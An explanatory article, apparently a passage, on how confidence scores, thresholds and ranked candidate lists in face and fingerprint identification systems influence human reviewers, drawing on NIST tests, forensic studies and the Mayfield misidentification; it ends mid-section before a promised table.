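# How confidence scores and result lists shape the way people read automated matches

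## What an automated search returns and how people come to rely on it

An automated identification system compares an image of an unknown person's face or fingerprint with a database of known people and shows the closest entries to a user. Police forces use such systems to identify people in security footage, and passport offices use them to catch people who apply twice under different names. A person usually reviews the entries and decides whether any of them is a match. The system's designer or the agency decides beforehand whether to show a score next to each entry, how many entries to show, in what order, and whether a search can return none. Two agencies could therefore run the same algorithm on the same photograph and show their staff quite different results.

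### From probe to screen

When a police officer searches a database for an unknown person in a still from a shop camera, the still is called the probe and the database is called the gallery. The software first finds the face in the still, then converts it into a template, a string of numbers that represents the face's features. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* calls these steps detection and feature extraction. Comparison comes next. Templates are small. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which benchmarks face recognition software, tested an algorithm that Clearview AI submitted in June 2024 and recorded a template of 2,048 bytes, made in about eight tenths of a second.

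The algorithm compares two templates and produces a single number, the similarity score, which the National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) describes as expressing how similar the two faces are. Most search algorithms repeat this comparison for every entry in the gallery, so a gallery of a million photographs yields a million scores. They then sort the results from highest to lowest.

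Somebody has to decide where to cut that sorted list. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary search for a woman called Marcia. The software returns a candidate list of eight names. Marcia leads with a score of 4.498, followed by Mei with 1.616, Mae with 0.750, and so on down to James with 0.007. James appears only because the list has a fixed length, so the software returns eight names however weak the scores. The evaluators then apply a threshold of 4.0 and ignore every score below it, which leaves only Marcia.

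The same illustration includes a clip in which the software loses Marcia's face twice and so runs three searches for her. One search puts her at the top with 4.498. Another puts her just behind a woman called Mary, 2.798 against 2.901. In the remaining search she scores 1.626 and ranks below both Mary and Maria. Her rank and score change with the part of the footage used, although the gallery stays the same. A user who saw only one of the two weaker lists would find the wrong woman on top, or no match at all if the system applied the threshold of 4.0.

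Working systems often limit results by both number and score. According to the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025), an operator can usually adjust how many top matches the system returns and the threshold a match has to reach. The FBI's face search returned between 2 and 50 candidates from more than 30 million photographs, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Face Recognition Technology* (2016).

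NIST's tests of the Clearview algorithm illustrate how much the threshold changes what a reviewer receives. The gallery held 1.6 million people, and the probes were border photographs taken ten to fifteen years after the gallery images. Without a threshold, every list had 50 entries, whether or not the person was in the gallery. A low threshold shortened the lists, and for people in the gallery they shrank towards a single entry, the correct one. At a high threshold, only about one in a hundred searches for people outside the gallery returned any candidate.

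Setting a threshold makes a search miss more people, and how many more depends heavily on the photographs. When NIST searched 1.6 million people with frontal mugshots and no threshold, the algorithm failed to put the right person first in 0.08% of searches. With a threshold that allowed a false candidate in only 0.3% of searches for people outside the gallery, it missed the right person in 0.23%. For profile mugshots, misses rose from 4.4% without a threshold to 12.9% with one. A strict threshold therefore adds few misses with good frontal images but many with poor ones, which shop cameras tend to supply. NIST (2019) had already found that in at least 5% of images the right person often ranked first but with a score too weak to separate true matches from false ones. It concluded that a human has to decide for such images.

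White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested how well people can find the right face in a result list or recognize that it is absent. The lists came from a system that the Australian passport office used against fraud. The software compared each applicant's photograph with more than a million passport images and returned the eight that scored highest. On half of the trials, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring of the eight with an earlier photograph of the applicant. They also shuffled the eight so that position carried no information. Thirty-six students gave the right answer on 45% of trials with adult faces. In a further experiment, passport officers who checked such lists as part of their job did no better than untrained participants. Specialist facial examiners did about 20 percentage points better than both groups,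 but only seven took part.

In an independent benchmark, the same algorithm placed the right person among the top eight in about 90% of searches. That figure does not account for the human review that follows, and White and colleagues estimated that reviewers' errors could cut it by half in operation. Their test lists contained the applicant far more often than real passport lists do, so their error rates do not apply directly to a passport office. This limitation casts less doubt on their finding that people who used the system daily did no better than novices.

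### Why a similarity score is not a probability

NIST distinguishes two tasks. One-to-one matching, or verification, confirms that a photograph shows the same person as another specific photograph, as when someone unlocks a phone or presents a passport. One-to-many matching, or identification, looks for the person anywhere in a database. Both tasks compare pairs of templates in the same way. Two images of the same person are a mated pair, and images of two different people are a non-mated pair. The false match rate is the share of non-mated pairs that score above the threshold.

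Each vendor chooses its own scale for scores. In the imaginary search for Marcia, a strong score was anything over 4.0. For the Clearview algorithm, NIST used a threshold of about 0.46, set so that only one in a thousand searches for men aged 30 to 45 who were not in the gallery would return a candidate. Even the highest-scoring stranger in a gallery of 1.6 million rarely reaches that threshold, but a user who saw "46%" beside a face would probably read it as about an even chance of a match. Another vendor could choose a scale on which strangers routinely score 90. A score becomes a confidence score when the screen presents it as the system's certainty, often with only the label changed.

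The same score also doesn't carry the same weight for everyone. NIST notes that false positives at a fixed threshold are typically more common for women than for men, except among teenagers, and its tests show that true matches score lower as the time between the photographs increases. A vendor could rescale its scores to correct for some of this. But the chance that a candidate is the right person would still depend on how many people the software searched and how likely it was that the person sought was among them, and a pair of images contains neither fact.

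### How many candidates are the right person

The size of the gallery matters because every additional stranger is another opportunity for a false match. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the standard formula. If FMR is the false match rate at the chosen threshold and N is the number of people in the gallery, the chance that a search for somebody outside the gallery returns at least one false candidate is

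1 − (1 − FMR)^N

If FMR is the false match rate, the chance that one stranger stays below the threshold is 1 − FMR. The chance that all N strangers stay below it is (1 − FMR)^N, so the chance that at least one does not is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N. The average number of false candidates is N × FMR.

Suppose that the gallery holds 1,000,000 people and the false match rate is one in a million. That rate looks very safe in a one-to-one check, where it would let through one impostor in a million. In a search of the whole gallery, it produces an average of one false candidate per search, and a 63% chance of at least one. The rate is realistic. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) puts modern systems' false positive rates below one in a million, with misses under 1%, on the kind of images that governments collect. An agency with this gallery would need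 a false match rate of about one in a billion to reduce the chance of a false candidate to one in a thousand.

Now suppose that the person in the probe is in the gallery half the time, and that the software finds the person in 90% of those cases. In 1,000 searches, 500 concern people in the gallery, and the software finds 450 of them. The searches also produce about 1,000 false candidates, so about 31% of the roughly 1,450 candidates are correct. Of the 500 searches for people outside the gallery, about 316 still return at least one face.

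The table varies one assumption at a time. The false match rate stays at one in a million, and the software always finds 90% of the people who are there to be found.

| Gallery | Person is in the gallery | False candidates per search | Chance of at least one | Share of candidates who are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | half the time | 0.1 | 10% | 82% |
| 1,000,000 | half the time | 1 | 63% | 31% |
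| 10,000,000 | half the time | 10 | over 99.9% | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | one time in ten | 1 | 63% | 8% |

A candidate with the same score could appear in any of these rows. To judge how far to trust that candidate, a reviewer needs to know the gallery size and roughly how often the people in the probes are in the gallery, which the score alone doesn't show.

The formula assumes that a search consists of N separate comparisons, but NIST warns that a significant minority of search algorithms do not work this way. Some of them adjust their scores so that false positives stay roughly constant as the gallery grows. The false positives of these algorithms can only be measured by testing actual searches. The formula also assumes that one false match rate applies to everybody. That is widely thought to be true for fingerprints and irises, but in face recognition the rate differs between demographic groups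 and between pairs of groups. NIST's fuller version therefore multiplies the number of people from each group in the gallery by the rate at which the searched person's group falsely matches that group, then adds up the results. If strangers of the same age and sex are the most likely to be falsely matched, a search for someone whose group makes up much of the gallery will return more false candidates than the average rate suggests.

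### Four choices about the screen

A designer who has the sorted scores in hand still has four things to settle.

One choice is whether to show the score. Without scores, the names in the imaginary search for Marcia look like eight comparable suspects. Showing the scores lets a reader see that the top entry's is far higher than the others, but it can also lead the reader to treat them as probabilities.

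Users can also tell from the order of the results which ones the algorithm scored highest, even when the scores are hidden, because most systems put the highest score first. White and colleagues removed this information by shuffling the list.

A longer list of results is more likely to include a correct match that ranks low, but it also includes more strangers whose faces resemble the probe. If the right person appears on 45% of lists, as in the worked example, and each list has ten faces, at most 4.5% of the faces shown are correct.

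The remaining choice is whether a search can return no faces. A system that returns a fixed-length list always fills it, even when the person in the probe is not in the gallery, which produces what is called a target-absent list. A system with a threshold can return an empty result. In the worked example it would do so in about one search in five, though in some of those searches the person would be in the gallery.

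In its guidance, the US Department of Justice urges law enforcement agencies to configure systems to reduce automation and confirmation bias, and in particular to weigh the benefits and risks of showing similarity scores. It also advises them to set a minimum threshold and override it only in urgent circumstances.

### Automation bias

Automation bias means giving an automated output more weight than it deserves. Much of the early evidence comes from aviation. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on her research with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. In a commission error, a person follows an automated instruction without checking it against other information, or despite information that contradicts it.

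In one of their experiments, 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

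Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid's wrong instructions led to more errors. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, even though the correct reading was on the same screen each time. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

Even so, the group with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the group without it, because the aid helped on the many occasions when it worked. The harm occurred mainly when the aid failed, which an overall accuracy figure doesn't show.

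The students underestimated how often the aid announced events, guessing about 81% when the true figure was 94%. Overconfidence in the aid therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and warning people that a system makes mistakes may not be enough to make them check it. The students were undergraduates in a crowded simulator with little at stake, so these rates don't show what an experienced examiner would do.

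Skitka proposed two explanations for the commission errors. People might act on the instruction without looking at anything else, or they might look at the gauge and discount it. The difference matters for screen design. A reviewer who confirms the top candidate without reading further down the list fits the first explanation. One who notices that the ears differ but decides the algorithm must be right fits the second.

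Experience offers limited protection, according to the evidence reviewed in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010). They found automation bias in novices and experts, in individuals and in teams, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. They also found that people become complacent, paying less attention to an automated task, when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice does not cure this. They linked both problems to attention. Their conclusion about training is a strong one to draw from studies of many different tasks, and some kind of training might still work for faces, but it does give a reason to examine the screen itself.

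In an identification system, a user makes a commission error by accepting a wrong candidate because the system returned it, ranked it first or gave it a high score. A user makes an omission error by failing to find someone the system did not return, for instance when an officer takes an empty result as proof that a suspect is not in the gallery.

The parallel with the cockpit is imperfect because the students had gauges that were always right, so following the aid against a gauge was plainly a mistake. A face reviewer has to rely on their own ability to compare strangers' faces, which is unreliable. Deferring to a good algorithm can make the reviewer more accurate, so agreement with it is not in itself evidence of bias. To test for bias, an experiment has to include cases where the algorithm is wrong and compare people who saw its output with people who did not.

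### Sensitivity and criterion

That comparison needs a way to separate two things that a plain accuracy figure runs together. A display might help people tell mated pairs from non-mated ones, or it might merely make them readier to say "same". Researchers call the ability to tell the pairs apart sensitivity, written d′, and the readiness to say "same" the criterion, written c. Both come from two proportions: the hit rate H, which is the share of mated pairs that a person calls "same", and the false alarm rate F, the share of non-mated pairs that the person also calls "same". In the form that Edakoth and colleagues use,

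d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 0.50 becomes 0, one of 0.84 becomes about 1, and one of 0.16 becomes about −1.

Imagine three reviewers who each judge 100 mated and 100 non-mated pairs.

| Reviewer | "Same" on mated pairs | "Same" on non-mated pairs | d′ | c |
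|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 84 | 16 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Ben | 93 | 31 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Clara | 69 | 31 | 1.0 | 0 |

Anna and Ben are equally good at telling faces apart. Ben says "same" more readily, as his negative criterion indicates, so he catches nine more true matches than Anna and accepts fifteen more false ones. Clara favours neither answer but is worse at telling faces apart. If seeing a score on the screen made Anna answer as Ben does, she would be more willing to accept a match but no better at telling faces apart. Someone who counted only the true matches found would record that as an improvement.

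Whether the change does harm depends on how rare true matches are. If Anna and Ben each judge 1,000 pairs, of which only 10 are mated, Anna will find about 8 mated pairs and wrongly accept about 158 others, while Ben will find about 9 and wrongly accept about 307.

Real reviewers can lean towards answering "different" instead. Edakoth and colleagues showed pairs of faces to 801 untrained people without telling them what any algorithm had concluded. Participants wrongly answered "same" 8.5% of the time for non-mated pairs that would pass a fairly lenient threshold, and they recognised 67% of the mated pairs. These rates give a sensitivity (d′) of 1.81 and a response bias (c) of 0.46, a clear leaning towards "different". Sensitivity was lower for pairs that would pass the strictest threshold tested. Each participant saw nine non-mated pairs and only three mated ones, and the researchers acknowledge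 that this mixture may have encouraged the answer "different".

A candidate list complicates the scoring because the reviewer can give more than two answers. When the person is on the list, the reviewer can pick the right face, pick a wrong one, or say that the person is not there. White and colleagues counted these separately as hits, misidentifications and misses. When the person was not on the list, they counted "not there" as a correct rejection. In an investigation, a miss leaves the person unidentified, while a misidentification also puts a stranger's name in the file.

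## Fingerprint and face lists with altered ranks and scores

In March 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings investigation to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Portland, Oregon. Spanish police had found the print on a plastic bag of detonators, and the FBI received an image of it through Interpol. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, searched for it in databases that held the prints of more than 47 million people. According to the *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, part of the US Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's 2006 report on the error, the search of criminal records returned 20 candidates with scores but no names. Mayfield's print had the fourth-highest score. Green decided that it matched and, in line with FBI practice, did not compare the remaining candidates. A second examiner confirmed the match, and the FBI put Mayfield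 under 24-hour surveillance and later arrested him. The print belonged to another man, Daoud, whom the Spanish police identified.

The FBI convened a panel of fingerprint experts, who partly blamed the "power of the IAFIS match" (IAFIS is the FBI's search system). The panel thought the computer's result and the pressure of a famous case led Green to expect a match. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Assessment of the Causes of the Fingerprint Misidentification* put more weight on the prints themselves. As many as ten features on Mayfield's finger were arranged in much the same way as on Daoud's. A search of several hundred million fingerprints picks out the ones most likely to confuse an examiner, so close lookalikes turn up far more often than when police compare a print with that of a suspect they already have. One panel member had spent 14 years on a board that investigated wrong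 identifications. He recalled 25 to 30 of them, and all but one had started with a computer search.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If examiners make mistakes because large databases contain lookalikes, hiding the scores or changing the order of the list will not remove the lookalikes. Those changes might help if examiners trust a candidate because the computer ranked it highly. Green did not choose the highest-scoring candidate, which counts against the simplest version of the second explanation, but a single case can't settle which explanation is right.

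### Moving the true print up and down the list

Dror and Wertheim (2011) tested the effect of rank directly in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*. AFIS (Automated Fingerprint Identification System) is the general name for software that searches fingerprint databases. The 23 participants were working examiners, all qualified to testify in court, and none knew about the experiment. They received the lists through the software they used for routine work. An examiner who knows that a list is a test has less reason to trust its order, so this secrecy makes the results more informative about real casework.

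The researchers used 160 crime-scene marks of medium or low quality, each with a known true print. They searched for each mark in a collection of fingerprints from just over 3,000 people, which produced lists of 10 candidates for half the marks and 20 for the other half. They then made five versions of each list. One lacked the true print, and the other four placed it first, near the top (second of 10 or third of 20), low down (eighth of 10 or fifteenth of 20) or last. Different examiners received different versions for the same mark, so the researchers could compare how people judged the same pair of prints at different positions in the list.

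Examiners had to compare the mark with every candidate, even after finding a match, and record each one as an identification, an exclusion or inconclusive. They worked through 3,680 lists and made 55,200 comparisons. The candidate was the true print in 1,832 of these comparisons.

They failed to identify the true print in 502 cases (27.4%), either excluding it or calling it inconclusive. The table shows the share they missed at each position.

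| Position of the true print | Missed, lists of 10 | Missed, lists of 20 | Missed, all lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 25.8% | 26.6% | 26.2% |
| Near the top | 30.9% | 25.7% | 28.3% |
| Low | 30.3% | 32.2% | 31.3% |
| Bottom | 23.7% | 29.0% | 26.3% |

These differences are no larger than chance would produce. Examiners found the true print about as often in last place as in first, whereas they would have done worst in last place if they had simply lost interest as they went down the list.

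Examiners spent significantly longer looking at the true print when it was at the top of the list than when it was anywhere else, even at the bottom, where the recorded time also included the extra clicks needed to submit the list.

Quick comparisons led to more misses, and among these the position of the print mattered. Dror and Wertheim fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability *p* of a miss from several factors at once. If *T* is the logarithm of the comparison time, their coefficients work out as

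ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 0.62 − 0.31*T* when the true print is at the top

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 1.97 − 0.59*T* when it is anywhere else

Examiners miss fewer prints when comparisons take longer, but the miss rate falls faster for prints lower in the list than for those at the top. At the speed where the model predicts that examiners will miss half of the lower prints, it predicts that they will miss about 40% of the top ones. The two predicted rates are equal at about 29%, close to the overall miss rate. For slower comparisons, the predicted rate is slightly higher at the top, at about 24% when it is 20% for lower prints. The differences for fast and slow comparisons largely cancel out, which is why the table shows so little difference between the two positions.

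Dror and Wertheim concluded that a low rank leads some examiners to hurry and so miss matches. They acknowledge that the link between time and error is only a correlation. The causation could run the other way, at least in part, because someone who begins to see a match will probably keep looking to confirm it.

### False identifications near the top

Examiners also wrongly judged 49 prints to be matches, 0.09% of all comparisons. Most of these prints were first or second on their lists. Dror and Wertheim suspected that 37 were misclicks, because the examiner had marked more than one print on the same list as a match. The remaining 12 were also concentrated near the top, although for lists of 20 the pattern was no longer statistically significant. The researchers were reluctant to dismiss the 37 altogether, since a careless click on a top candidate could come from expecting a match there.

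A simpler explanation for the clustering is that examiners may have picked a wrong print because it resembled the mark, regardless of its rank. The software had sorted the wrong prints by similarity, and the researchers moved only the true one, so the wrong print nearest the top was usually the one that most resembled the mark.

In reply, Dror and Wertheim point to lists on which an examiner accepted a wrong print although the true one was also there. This happened four times on lists of 20, and each time the wrong print was in first or second place and the true print was further down. They argue that similarity can't explain such errors, because the true print was the better match. But examiners judged the candidates one by one, and anyone who started at the top would have seen the lookalike first. There were also very few such errors. Without the possible slips, none of the four remains,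 and the pattern on lists of 10 isn't statistically significant.

The low rate of false identifications doesn't show that such errors are rare in practice. A collection of 3,000 people contains few close lookalikes, and the FBI's database in the Mayfield case held over 15,000 times as many people.

### Changing the scores

In a second experiment, with new marks, the researchers altered the scores next to the candidates. On some lists they spread the scores further apart, raising the highest and lowering the lowest. On some they also shuffled the prints, so that each print got a random rank and the score for that rank.

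Examiners missed 304 of 1,224 true prints (24.8%). Spreading the scores did not significantly change this rate, but shuffling the prints raised the odds of a miss by about 47%.

Shuffling changed the scores as well as the ranks, although this result is often taken to be about rank alone. The average score next to the true print dropped from 2,936 on lists in their original order to 1,539 on shuffled ones. The extra misses could therefore have come from the lower rank, the lower score or both. In a further analysis, examiners missed fewer true prints when the score beside them was higher, and Dror and Wertheim suggest that the examiners were deferring to the score. Stretching the scale had no clear effect on misses, but this does not show that examiners ignored the scores.

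There were 31 false identifications, again mostly near the top of the list and in quick comparisons. On lists of 10, they were more common when the prints had been shuffled. This is some evidence that rank had an effect, because the first print on a shuffled list has no special resemblance to the mark. But there were too few errors to analyse how position and shuffling interacted, so similarity may still account for much of the clustering near the top.

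The third experiment varied the position of the true print, the order of the others and the spread of the scores together. Examiners missed 285 of 1,832 true prints, or 15.6%, and none of the changes by itself had a significant effect on misses. Position did not affect how long examiners looked, although it had in the first experiment. Examiners spent more time on prints with higher scores.

Dror and Wertheim then searched for combinations of factors that predicted misses. They found several, but some of the relationships were the opposite of what they had expected. In the model they chose, for instance, misses tended to increase with comparison time. A model chosen by trying many combinations needs to be confirmed with new data, and this model conflicts with the pattern in their first experiment.

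### Do examiners follow the machine?

Later authors usually cite the project's journal article, *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012), and some oversimplify its findings. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, write that the researchers randomized the order of the results and that examiners more often identified whichever print came first, whether or not it matched. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, cite the 2012 article for the claim that both position and score can influence judgments.

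In the experiment on position, the researchers moved the true print rather than randomizing the lists. Examiners identified it about as often at the bottom as at the top, but their false identifications clustered near the top. These 49 errors affected at most 1.3% of the lists. An examiner who followed the machine would have accepted the first candidate on every list, including the roughly 1,850 that did not contain the true print.

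If an inconclusive answer counts as not saying "same", the examiners had a hit rate of 72.6% and a false alarm rate of 0.09%. This gives a criterion of about 1.3, a very strong leaning away from identification. The wrong prints were probably easier to reject than those from a national database would be, so this criterion doesn't describe fingerprint examiners in general. But these examiners missed ten times as many true prints as they accepted wrong ones.

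In the first experiment, rank affected how examiners divided their time, and they were more likely to miss a matching print lower on the list when they compared it quickly. Across the first two experiments, wrong identifications were more likely near the top of the list, and rank and similarity probably both contributed. In the third, participants looked longer at candidates with higher scores, but the scores had no clear effect on the final decision.

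### Scores of 98, 90 and 84 on three wrong faces

Stewart and Kukucka tested whether scores influence how members of the public compare faces. They recruited 156 American adults online, told them that the study compared two facial recognition programs, and excluded seven who guessed its real purpose, leaving 149. In one task, participants saw a surveillance image of an armed robber and three faces that the software had supposedly returned. The researchers had actually found the faces by searching the internet for people who looked similar, so presumably none was the robber.

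Each face came with a "biometric confidence score" of 98, 90 or 84. For each participant, the researchers randomly chose which face got which score. Participants rated how similar each face was to the robber's on a scale from 1 to 7, then picked the one they believed was the robber or answered "none of them".

| Score next to the face | Average similarity rating | Share of those who picked a face |
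|---|---|---|
| 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |

The ratings followed the scores, but the choices did not. Of the 110 people who picked a face, 38 chose the one labelled 98, 35 the one labelled 90 and 37 the one labelled 84. Another 37 answered that none of the faces matched, and two gave no answer. With a sample of 110, the true share choosing the highest score could be anywhere from about 26% to 43%, so a strong preference for that score is unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

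The scores also may not have caused the difference in ratings. The first face always had a score of 98, the second 90 and the third 84, so these data can't show whether people rated the first face highest because of its score or because it came first.

A more serious gap is that no group saw the same three faces without scores. All three scores were 84 or higher, and 74% of participants picked one of the wrong faces. The high scores may have convinced people that the robber had to be among the three, even if the differences between the scores did not affect which face they picked. In the terms of the earlier example with Anna and Ben, the scores could have shifted everyone's criterion, and comparing one score with another would not reveal that shift.

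In the study's other task, participants saw three different faces with biographical details instead of scores. The details, also assigned at random, described one man as a repeat offender, one as already in prison at the time of the crime and one as a Coast Guard veteran. Of the 84 people who picked a face, 51.2% chose the supposed repeat offender, 26.2% the man in prison and 22.6% the veteran. The effect on similarity ratings was weaker, with averages of 3.53, 3.22 and 3.14 respectively. The biographical details affected choices more clearly than the scores had.

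Stewart and Kukucka offer two possible reasons for the contrast. A story about a criminal past may be more persuasive than a number. Or participants may have found the biographical task harder because its faces were Black and most participants were white, and people are generally worse at comparing faces of another race. Neither explains why the scores changed participants' ratings but not their choices about the same faces.

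### How far to trust the face experiment

Most participants failed the attention check at the end, which asked them to pick out the true statements from a list of six about what they had seen, such as whether one person had a score of 66. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who made more than one mistake, but that would have left only 21 of the 149 participants, so they kept everyone. They argue that inattentive participants usually make an effect look smaller. If so, the even split in choices could partly reflect people who had stopped paying attention to the scores by the time they chose.

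Each participant made only one decision with scores, about one set of three faces. A reviewer, whose comments appear with *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, objected that participants therefore had no chance to learn how reliable the software was. A passport officer or police analyst sees many results and may gain or lose trust in the scores. The same reviewer pointed out that quick judgments by untrained people resemble the work of passport officers more than that of forensic examiners, who spend a long time comparing faces feature by feature.

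The robber was also never on the list, so everyone who picked a face was wrong. In a working system, the highest score often belongs to the right person, and trusting it helps when it does. An experiment that uses only lists without the culprit can measure the harm from misleading scores, but it can't show whether that harm outweighs the benefit from accurate ones.

However, the three faces did not look much like the robber. Students who rated the resemblance beforehand gave them averages between 2.95 and 3.73 out of 7. Stewart and Kukucka expect scores to have more influence when the candidates are close lookalikes, as they often are in a search of a large database. This is plausible because people have more reason to rely on a score when they can't decide from the faces alone, but their experiment did not vary how similar the faces were.

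### What the fingerprint and face studies have in common

In both studies, the display affected the steps before a decision more clearly than the decision itself. Experienced examiners, who made thousands of fingerprint comparisons that they believed were real work, looked longer at prints that were ranked higher. Members of the public, who spent a few minutes on a single set of faces, saw more resemblance when a face had a higher score or appeared earlier in the list.

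Dror and Wertheim explain how rank or score can change an examiner's answer. A person who compares two prints gathers evidence until it is strong enough for an answer. Rank or score may push the person slightly towards one answer, but this changes the outcome only if the evidence was already close to the dividing line. A clear match will remain a match wherever it appears on the list, while the answer is more likely to change when an examiner compares a smudged print in a hurry. If this account is right, an average over easy and difficult cases will understate the effect on the difficult ones.

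It would also help to explain the Mayfield error. The mark from the Madrid bag was imperfect and Mayfield's print was unusually similar, so even a slight bias could have affected the conclusion. We don't know whether the computer result introduced one. The inspector general found clearer evidence that Green had reasoned backwards, letting Mayfield's print influence how he read the mark. Of the 15 features Green charted as shared with Mayfield's print, five corresponded to nothing on Daoud's finger, and Green had not recorded those five in the mark before he saw Mayfield's print.

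Neither study cleanly separates the effect of a score from the effect of rank. In the fingerprint study, shuffling the prints changed rank and score together, and in the face study, the face with the highest score always came first. One-to-one checks avoid this problem because they have only one candidate, so there is no rank.

### Hiding scores and shuffling candidates

If rank and score can mislead reviewers, one remedy is to remove both. Gibb and Riemen report that the Dutch national police, where Riemen works, are considering hiding the score and shuffling the candidate list in their fingerprint system. The police have not adopted either change, and Gibb and Riemen say the idea needs more research. Dutch examiners still see each candidate's score, but not the person's name.

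They are concerned about missed matches. If 95% of the matches an examiner finds are in first place, the examiner will learn to expect them there and may rush through or skip the rest of the list. Shuffling the list removes that expectation because a match is equally likely to appear in any position.

Shuffling also discards information that is often correct. Suppose half of all 20-candidate lists contain the right person, who is in first place 95% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be in any of the other positions. Before anyone looks at the prints, the first candidate has a 47.5% chance of being the right person, and each of the others has a chance of about 0.13%. After shuffling, every candidate has a 2.5% chance, and the examiner no longer knows where extra care is most likely to help.

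How much time shuffling adds depends on how the agency works. An examiner who starts at the top and stops at the match reaches it after an average of 1.5 comparisons on the ranked list and 10.5 on the shuffled one. A list without a match takes 20 comparisons either way. If only one list in ten contains the right person, the average over all lists rises by 5%, from about 18.2 comparisons to 19.1. If nine in ten do, the average more than triples, from about 3.4 to 11.5. Agencies that require examiners to complete every list, as in Dror and Wertheim's experiments, would need no extra comparisons.

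Shuffling increased the number of missed matches in Dror and Wertheim's second experiment and had no significant effect in their third. Neither experiment is a fair test of the remedy, because the examiners believed the shuffled lists were ranked and still saw scores that now belonged to the wrong prints. An examiner who knows the order is random and sees no scores might look at every candidate with equal care. White and colleagues shuffled their face lists and left out the scores, and their participants still made many errors, but the study had no ranked list for comparison.

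Dror and Wertheim themselves call it "far from clear" that randomizing the order is justified, and would first want to know whether the ranking helps examiners more than it misleads them. Stewart and Kukucka are stricter. They hold that a correct decision has no value as an expert comparison if it rests on information other than the images, because a court may treat the software's result and the examiner's opinion as two separate pieces of evidence. If the examiner relied on the software, the court would be counting the same evidence twice.

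Which view is more convincing depends partly on the purpose of the review. Investigators looking for a missing person can reasonably use every clue, including the rank. When an examiner testifies that two prints match, independence from the software matters more. An agency could use the ranked list to find candidates, then give the chosen pair to another examiner without the rank or score. The Dutch system partly follows this approach. Two more examiners compare the mark with the nominated print one-to-one, and neither can see the other's opinion. However, only marks with a reported match reach this stage, so the examiners might guess that a colleague has already found a match.

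Hiding the rank wouldn't protect anyone from a lookalike such as Mayfield's print, because the software would still list it and an examiner would still have to notice the differences.

### Showing the score after a recorded judgment

Linear sequential unmasking keeps the information but controls when examiners see it. An examiner first studies the evidence with potentially misleading information hidden, records a judgment, and only then sees the rest. The examiner may change the judgment, but both the original and the change stay on file.

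Dutch examiners already do this with the fingerprints themselves. They mark the features they see in the crime-scene print in green, yellow or red, according to how sure they are, and lock this analysis before they see the candidate's print. If the candidate's print helps them notice another feature, they mark it in blue. A reviewer can later see how much of the match depends on the blue features. This addresses the backward reasoning in the Mayfield case, where five of the 15 features would have been marked in blue.

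Stewart and Kukucka propose treating scores the same way. The user would compare the faces and record a decision before seeing the software's scores. They acknowledge that this wouldn't necessarily prevent bias, since the user could still change a sound decision after seeing a high score. But the record would show that the change came after the score. An agency could then check how often its staff revise their decisions and, where the correct answer is known, whether the revisions are improvements.

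A ranked list reveals much of this even without numbers, so the system would have to shuffle the candidates for the first judgment. It could then restore the original order when it shows the scores. Even with the order shuffled, the user would know that the software had selected every face for its resemblance to the probe.

Neither Dror and Wertheim nor Stewart and Kukucka tested delaying the scores, so we can't tell from their work how it affects accuracy. Delaying them has a clear advantage over permanent shuffling, because reviewers eventually see the ranking and can look again at a highly ranked candidate they dismissed. It also takes longer, and reviewers in a hurry might enter a careless first answer just to see the scores.

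Stewart and Kukucka also suggest adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as people who were already dead. Police similarly include known innocents in the line-ups they show witnesses. Anyone who picked one of these faces would definitely be wrong, so an agency could measure mistakes even in cases where it doesn't know who the offender is.

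## Showing a match verdict or a similarity score in one-to-one face checks

At an electronic passport gate, software compares the photograph stored in a traveller's passport with one the gate has just taken. The gate's designer can show the supervising officer the similarity score or only the verdict, "same" or "different", which depends on whether the score reaches a threshold. A verdict is easier to act on, but it hides how close the score was to the threshold.

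The officer is there to overrule the gate when it admits an impostor or turns away a genuine traveller. This depends on the officer judging the faces independently of the gate's verdict.

### How a label changes the judgement of a pair

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, tested whether people can do this. Thirty students judged 210 pairs of faces, only 15 of which showed different people. Each pair had a coloured label in the corner: "same" in green, "different" in red or "unresolved" in yellow. The labels were right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and unresolved for the rest. The researchers, not software, assigned the labels and rotated them between participants so that every pair appeared with a right, a wrong and an unresolved label.

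They told these students to ignore the labels. They told another 30 that most labels were right but some were wrong, and that they should check each pair carefully. The table shows how often each group judged the faces correctly.

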